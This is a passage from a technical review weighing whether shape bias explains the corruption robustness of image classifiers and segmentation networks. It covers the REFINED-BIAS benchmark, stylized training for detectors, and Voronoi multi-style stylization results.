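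Blur is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so if we use it to measure reliance on texture, we can't use that measurement as independent evidence that relying on texture makes networks vulnerable to corruptions. The network trained only on stylized images does badly on blur, so this method might well count it as relying heavily on texture, although it seldom gives the texture answer in the cue-conflict test.

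### The REFINED-BIAS benchmark

Kim and colleagues agree that shape leaks into the texture cue, and add that one cue is often clearer than the other. When they asked people to name both categories in cue-conflict images, 78% of the shape answers were correct, compared with only 42% of the texture answers. A network can also recognize the "texture" category from a leaked piece of contour, and the test then counts its use of shape as a preference for texture.

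Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses and iPods, have distinctive shapes, and ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have distinctive textures. To make a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. They also removed unclear examples by hand. People identified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

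The score depends on how highly a network ranks the correct category among all its possible answers, with a maximum of 1. A network's shape sensitivity is its average score on shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on texture images. Unlike the old ratio, shape sensitivity doesn't rise merely because a network gets worse at texture. The results below are all for ResNet-50.

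| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylized images and photographs | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Both, then tuned on photographs | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| DeepAugment | 35.6% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| AugMix | 31.8% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| PRIME | 33.8% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 18.7% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

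Joint training on stylized images and photographs clearly raises shape sensitivity on the benchmark, which contains no style-transferred images. Familiarity with stylized images therefore can't fully explain why stylized training affects the old shape-bias score.

Leaving aside networks trained against adversarial attacks, though, the jointly trained network has the highest cue-conflict score of 20 networks but only the eleventh-highest shape sensitivity. Eight networks trained with newer recipes, which blend training images or hide parts of them, all have lower cue-conflict scores than the ordinary network and higher shape sensitivity than the jointly trained one. They handle both cues well, which the cue-conflict score can't show because it is a ratio. Conversely, one network trained against strong adversarial attacks has a cue-conflict score of 74% but a shape sensitivity of only 0.43,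 below that of the ordinary network.

There are reasons to doubt that the new score is the correct one. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it showed a stronger preference for shape after training meant to encourage one, such as stylized training, so it is less useful as independent evidence that such training works. The shift also disappeared when they used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures. Because the shape images are white outlines on black, a network trained on edge maps would have an advantage much like the one that stylized networks may have in the cue-conflict test.

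### What a faulty score would change

If the cue-conflict score can rise without the network relying more on shape, a network with a high score and poor robustness is not a clear counterexample to the shape explanation. The edge-map network is the most important case.

That network's training images included no paintings, so familiarity with stylized pictures is unlikely to explain its score. If familiarity inflates the scores of stylized networks, the edge-map network's measured lead in shape answers may be too small. Patch shuffling, which involves no style transfer, provides a partial second check. The next table shows accuracy on 4×4 shuffled images for Mummadi and colleagues' networks, with and without style randomization. Lower accuracy suggests less reliance on local patches.

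| Training images | Without style randomization | With style randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 67.2% | 42.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| Edge maps | 34.1% | 28.4% |

The edge-map network has the lowest accuracy in both columns, so two tests with different weaknesses both indicate that it relies less on local texture than the photograph network does. However, the false borders between patches may lower accuracy more for a network trained on edges. The two tests also differ on the relative size of some effects. Adding style randomization to the photograph network lowers its accuracy on shuffled images by 25 points, about three quarters of the drop from training on edge maps, but adds only 23 shape answers in the cue-conflict test, a quarter of the 92 that edge maps add.

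The finding that edge maps don't make networks robust doesn't depend on the shape-bias score, since it compares only training images and accuracy. We need the score for the further claim that reliance on shape doesn't help. A defender of the shape explanation can reply that the edge-map network learned thin outlines instead of overall form. That is reasonable, but the same standard has to apply to stylized networks, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that those networks often depend on local details too. If the rise from 22% to 81% can't be read as greater reliance on shape, the shape explanation also lacks its main measurement of the change that is supposed to cause the robustness. This matters less for the augmentation explanation, which needs the score only for the claim that shape bias is a by-product.

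Doubts about the shape-bias score help the shape explanation more when networks are robust despite a low score. A network trained with the newer PyTorch recipe has a lower cue-conflict score than the ordinary network but is much more accurate on corrupted images. On REFINED-BIAS, its shape sensitivity is higher than the ordinary network's, at 0.75 against 0.56. Its robustness is therefore poor evidence that shape is unimportant.

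### Corruption tests with the newer measures

Nobody seems to have used any of these measures to repeat Mummadi and colleagues' comparison of photographs, edge maps, stylized images and blends. The closest study is *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, which compared how well several scores predict a network's average robustness. It tested 43 pretrained networks on simple corruptions, including noise, blur and reduced contrast, but not on ImageNet-C.

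| Score | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Cue-conflict shape bias | 0.79 |
| Shape bias from separate shape and texture images | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on shape images | 0.89 |
| Average accuracy on shape and texture images, relative to clean accuracy | 0.95 |

The ability to use shape predicts robustness better than a preference for shape, and the ability to use either shape or texture predicts it best. This fits the weaker version of the shape explanation, in which networks fall back on shape when texture is unreliable. But flattened and scrambled images are themselves corrupted, so we would expect accuracy on them to correlate with accuracy on other corrupted images. The networks also differ in size, design and training data, which could contribute to the correlation.

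The correlations leave out the stylized networks. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 63.3% for the stylized ResNet-101 and 66.5% for the ordinary one. For the transformers, it was 67.2% for the stylized version and 73.0% for the ordinary one. It isn't clear whether these figures are already adjusted for accuracy on clean images. If they aren't, dividing by clean accuracy puts the stylized ResNet-101 ahead, 72% to 67%, and makes the transformers equal. Blur was again the main weakness of the stylized ResNet-101, with an accuracy of 37.2% compared with 61.6% for the ordinary network.

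We can roughly compare Kim and colleagues' shape sensitivities with the ImageNet-C accuracies that Gavrikov and Keuper measured for seven ResNet-50s.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 41.1% |
| PixMix | 0.66 | 51.9% |
| Both, then tuned on photographs | 0.68 | 43.6% |
| Stylized images and photographs | 0.73 | 46.9% |
| AugMix | 0.73 | 50.8% |
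| Newer PyTorch recipe | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| PRIME | 0.80 | 55.3% |

The rank correlation is 0.61, compared with 0.46 for Kim and colleagues' cue-conflict scores. Without PixMix, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.37. The two groups may have tested different versions of PixMix, which is some reason to exclude it. Its cue-conflict score is 32% in one study and 23% in the other, while the other six networks' scores differ by at most 3 points between the studies. Still, the result is only suggestive, because removing one network changes it so much.

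The new measure therefore makes the link between shape and robustness look stronger than the old one. But every method in the table that improves on ordinary training also varies the training images more, so both explanations predict the link. AugMix and joint stylized training reach the same shape sensitivity, yet AugMix is 3.9 points more accurate on corrupted images. Its 2.9-point lead in clean accuracy probably explains only part of this gap.

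## Stylized training in object detection and segmentation

Object detection draws a box around each object in a picture, and semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or sky. Both tasks require a network to work out where objects end, so reliance on shape could matter more than it does for classifying whole images. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument for detection, reasoning that the correct boxes line up with the overall shapes of objects. Adding Stylized-ImageNet to a detector's pre-training data raised its score on uncorrupted images from 70.7 to 75.1.

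### Detectors trained on stylized scenes

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues stylized the detection images themselves, repainting each training image once, as in Stylized-ImageNet. They used PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which shows German streets. They trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone on the original images, the stylized images or both, and tested it on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

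The score is average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its *intersection over union* with the true box is high enough. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have an intersection over union of 80/120, or 67%. PASCAL VOC requires 50%. The other two datasets also average over stricter thresholds, so their scores are lower. Each cell below gives the clean score, the average score under corruption and, in parentheses, the share of the clean score that is kept under corruption.

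| Dataset | Trained on original images | Trained on stylized images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 → 48.6 (60.4%) | 68.0 → 50.0 (73.5%) | 80.4 → 56.2 (69.9%) |
| COCO | 36.3 → 18.2 (50.2%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (65.6%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (58.9%) |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 → 12.2 (33.4%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (51.5%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47.4%) |

Training on both ordinary and stylized images gave the best scores under corruption on all three datasets and lowered scores on clean images only slightly. Training only on stylized images preserved the largest share of the clean score under corruption, but the clean score was so low that on COCO this detector did worse under corruption than the one trained only on ordinary images.

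Stylized training helps detectors about as much as it helps classifiers. Joint training raised the share of clean accuracy that a ResNet-50 classifier kept on corrupted images by 9.1 points. For detectors, the share of clean average precision kept rose by 9.5 points on PASCAL VOC, 8.7 on COCO and 14.0 on Cityscapes. If stylized training works by teaching shape, and detection depends more on shape than classification does, we would expect the detection gains to be clearly larger, but only the Cityscapes gain is. The comparison is rough because average precision and accuracy are different scores.

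Michaelis and colleagues, following Geirhos and colleagues, attribute the gain to a reduced focus on texture, but they also call stylization "a simple data augmentation technique". They did not measure shape bias, so their results fit either explanation.

They also rebuilt the detectors of Geirhos and colleagues, which used stylized images only in pre-training. On clean PASCAL VOC images, the best of three stylized versions scored 79.0, compared with 78.9 without stylized images. The original gain of 4.4 points almost vanished with a stronger baseline, which weakens the evidence that detectors benefit from shape-based features. Stylized pre-training still raised the score under corruption from 45.7 to as much as 50.6, but stylizing the detection images raised it more, by 7.6 points.

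The benefit extends beyond the ImageNet-C corruptions. On a version of Cityscapes with realistic simulated fog, joint training raised the score in the thickest fog from 18.7 to 26.2. On real driving images, a detector trained on daytime scenes improved from 21.5 to 22.5 at night, and one trained in clear weather improved from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow. The real-weather gains are small, perhaps because the weather was mild and the ordinary detector already performed fairly well in it.

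### Damage to outlines

Stylization can also damage the outlines that these tasks depend on. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) stylized COCO in *Trapped in texture bias?* and found that strong stylization sometimes made contours fade until whole objects disappeared into the background. Even at zero stylization strength, passing an image through the encoder and decoder slightly altered shapes, especially those of small objects.

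Michaelis and colleagues expected stylization to hurt instance segmentation, in which a network traces the exact region of each object, but the results followed the same pattern as detection. On Cityscapes, joint training on original and stylized images raised the score under corruption from 10.0 to 14.9. Training on stylized images therefore helps even though they make outlines, as well as texture, less reliable. This doesn't refute the shape explanation, because most outlines presumably survive stylization.

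### Random colours instead of paintings

In *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) noticed that stylized Cityscapes images were noisy, so training on them might improve robustness partly because the images are corrupted. They wanted a method that encourages models to rely on shape without adding corruption.

Their method uses the segmentation labels to fill every region of a class with one random colour, then blends this painted version with the photograph. For a network built on ResNet-50, the painted version made up 70% to 99% of the blend. Half of each training batch consisted of these blends.

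Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between a class's predicted and true pixels divided by their union, averaged over classes. The network's mIoU rose from 10.7% to 35.7% on images with Gaussian noise and from 52.7% to 64.2% on images with reduced contrast, and stayed at about 76% on clean images. The network did slightly worse on images with defocus blur or JPEG compression, which Kamann and colleagues attribute to damaged object boundaries.

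They credit the gains to shape bias and tested this by replacing the texture of one class at a time with its average colour. Their network then found 78.6% of car pixels, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary network. But their network had trained on blends dominated by flat colour, so familiarity with flat colour could explain part of this result.

Two less successful versions of the method reveal more about the cause. In one, they painted each class in its average colour, which removes texture but keeps colours predictable. Robustness did not improve. In the other, they used random colours but left none of the photograph visible in the painted half of the batch. This network segmented both photographs and texture-free images well, but it was no more robust to corruptions. They suspect that it learned to treat the two kinds of image separately. As with edge maps in classification, being able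 to recognize images without texture was not enough to make the network robust.

### Several styles in one image

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) measured both shape bias and robustness in segmentation networks trained on stylized images. They divided each image into Voronoi cells by choosing random points and assigning every pixel to the nearest one. They then used AdaIN to give each cell the style of a different painting. A car spanning two cells might have blue brushwork on its bonnet and orange brushwork on its doors, so a sudden change of texture no longer reliably marks the edge of an object.

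They varied the number of cells from 1 to 32. With 16 cells, they also varied the probability of stylizing each cell, from 25% to 100%. They trained two networks from scratch, the convolutional DeepLabV3+ and the transformer SegFormer, on 2,975 Cityscapes images with 19 classes. They repeated each run three times.

Their shape-bias measure uses the shape images, with flattened textures, and the scrambled texture images from *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*. If $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are a network's mIoU on the shape and texture images, its shape bias is

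$$\frac{Q_S/S}{Q_S/S+Q_T/T},\qquad S=25.99,\quad T=36.43$$

The constants are the average scores of 22 other segmentation networks on the same images. Dividing by them keeps the easier kind of image from dominating the shape-bias measure. The ordinary DeepLabV3+ scores 19.90 on shape images and 29.83 on texture images. This division gives 0.77 and 0.82, so its shape bias is 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.82), or 0.48.

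To measure robustness, Hamscher and colleagues averaged mIoU over noise, reduced contrast, blur, the removal of coarse structure, and phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's frequency components. They then divided this average by the mIoU on clean images. The table shows the results for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes. Hamscher and colleagues give exact robustness scores for only two of these settings and describe or plot the others.

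| Training images | Clean mIoU | Shape bias | Share of clean mIoU kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 74.4% | 0.48 | 27.1% |
| One style per image | 59.9% | 0.77 | About the same as photographs |
| 4 cells | 63.1% | 0.79 | Below 16 cells with 75% stylized |
| 16 cells | 63.4% | 0.79 | 53.9%, the highest |
| 16 cells, 75% stylized | 66.2% | 0.68 | Above 4 cells |
| 16 cells, 50% stylized | 71.1% | 0.66 | Well above photographs |
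| 16 cells, 25% stylized | 71.9% | 0.61 | Well above photographs |
| Flattened textures, mild | 52.4% | 0.84 | Slightly above photographs |
| Flattened textures, strong | 45.6% | 0.86 | Slightly above photographs |

Multiplying the relative scores by the clean scores gives an average mIoU under corruption of about 34% with 16 cells, compared with 20% for photographs. The robustness gain therefore isn't just a result of dividing by a lower clean score.

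### Whether the most shape-biased network is the most robust

For DeepLabV3+, Hamscher and colleagues report that the stylized setting with the highest shape bias used 4 cells, but the most robust network used 16. This mismatch means little by itself, because both settings have a shape bias that rounds to 0.79.

The network trained with one style per image is a much better test of whether shape bias causes robustness. Moving from photographs to 16-cell images raised shape bias by 0.31 and the robustness score by 26.8 points. If shape bias caused that gain in proportion, the single-style network, with a shape bias of 0.77, should have scored about 52%, but it stayed near the ordinary network's 27%. Training with only a quarter of the 16 cells stylized gave a lower shape bias than the single-style network's, 0.61, but much better robustness. The network trained with 75% of the cells stylized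 was also more robust than the 4-cell network, although its shape bias was 0.11 lower.

The results for noise alone support the same conclusion. Stylizing 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells protected DeepLabV3+ from noise about as well as stylizing all of them, while shape bias ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. However, partial stylization gave almost no protection against blur, and protection against the removal of coarse structure increased with the share of stylized cells, differences that a single robustness score does not show.

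SegFormer fits the shape explanation better. Its shape bias was 0.65 with photographs, 0.81 with one style or 4 cells, 0.79 with 8 cells and 0.78 with 16. Its robustness score rose from 32.5% with photographs to a high of 57.8% with 4 cells. One style per image scored nearly as high, and more than 4 cells lowered the score. The 4-cell network was therefore the most robust and tied for the highest shape bias, but the stylized settings differ in shape bias by only 0.03. Clean mIoU fell as the number of cells increased, so too many styles may simply have made the images harder for SegFormer to learn from.

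Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with robustness in stylized models. This holds reasonably well for SegFormer, but the single-style DeepLabV3+ is a clear exception. The number of styles within an image seems to matter for that network in a way its shape bias doesn't reflect. Perhaps it can adjust to one unfamiliar style across a whole image, but not to several at once.

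The failure of single-style training is still puzzling, because Michaelis and colleagues also used one style per image on Cityscapes, and their detector became much more robust. Their detector started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while Hamscher and colleagues trained from scratch. The tasks and corruptions differ too, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Hamscher and colleagues report corruption scores only for Cityscapes. On PASCAL Context, a set of everyday scenes, they report that shape bias fell as the number of cells increased.

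### Comparisons between existing segmentation networks

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* provides better correlational evidence for the shape bias explanation. Across 23 segmentation networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and robustness ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 on Cityscapes and from 0.40 to 0.75 on ADE20k, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, depending on how the texture images were made. In classification, accuracy on shape and texture images together predicted robustness best, but in segmentation, accuracy on texture images added little to the prediction.

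Much of this correlation may come from differences in architecture, since transformers were both more shape-biased and more robust than convolutional networks. The link is less obvious within one architecture. Among the three transformers in the paper's main Cityscapes results, robustness rose (0.53, 0.56, 0.57) as shape bias fell (0.65, 0.58, 0.57), though three networks are too few to establish a trend.

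### The missing control

These studies lack a condition that raises shape bias without varying appearance, like the edge-map training that Mummadi and colleagues used for classification. A joint rise in shape bias and robustness therefore fits either of the earlier causal diagrams.

Hamscher and colleagues trained networks on flattened textures, without any paintings. These networks had the highest shape bias of all, yet DeepLabV3+ became only slightly more robust and SegFormer moderately more robust. This counts against shape bias as the explanation, but the shape-bias measure uses the same kind of flattened image, which gave these networks an unfair advantage on it.

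Flattening also removes some shape information. *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion* (Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepLabV3+ trained on flattened Cityscapes images did especially badly on objects with faint boundaries. Intersection over union fell from 82% to 50% for pavements, whose borders were often hard to see in the flattened images.

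Heinert and colleagues also trained a network that might make a better control. Its training images were 80% photographs and 20% flattened images. Its mIoU was 70.2% on photographs, only 2.4 points below the ordinary network's, and 54.5% on mildly flattened images, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary network. It had therefore learned to segment images without relying on texture, with little loss of accuracy on photographs and without training on any new styles. They tested it on images from a driving simulator, but not on images with noise, blur or simulated weather. Testing it on those corruptions, and measuring its shape bias separately, would show whether relying on shape helps segmentation networks when the training images don't vary in style.
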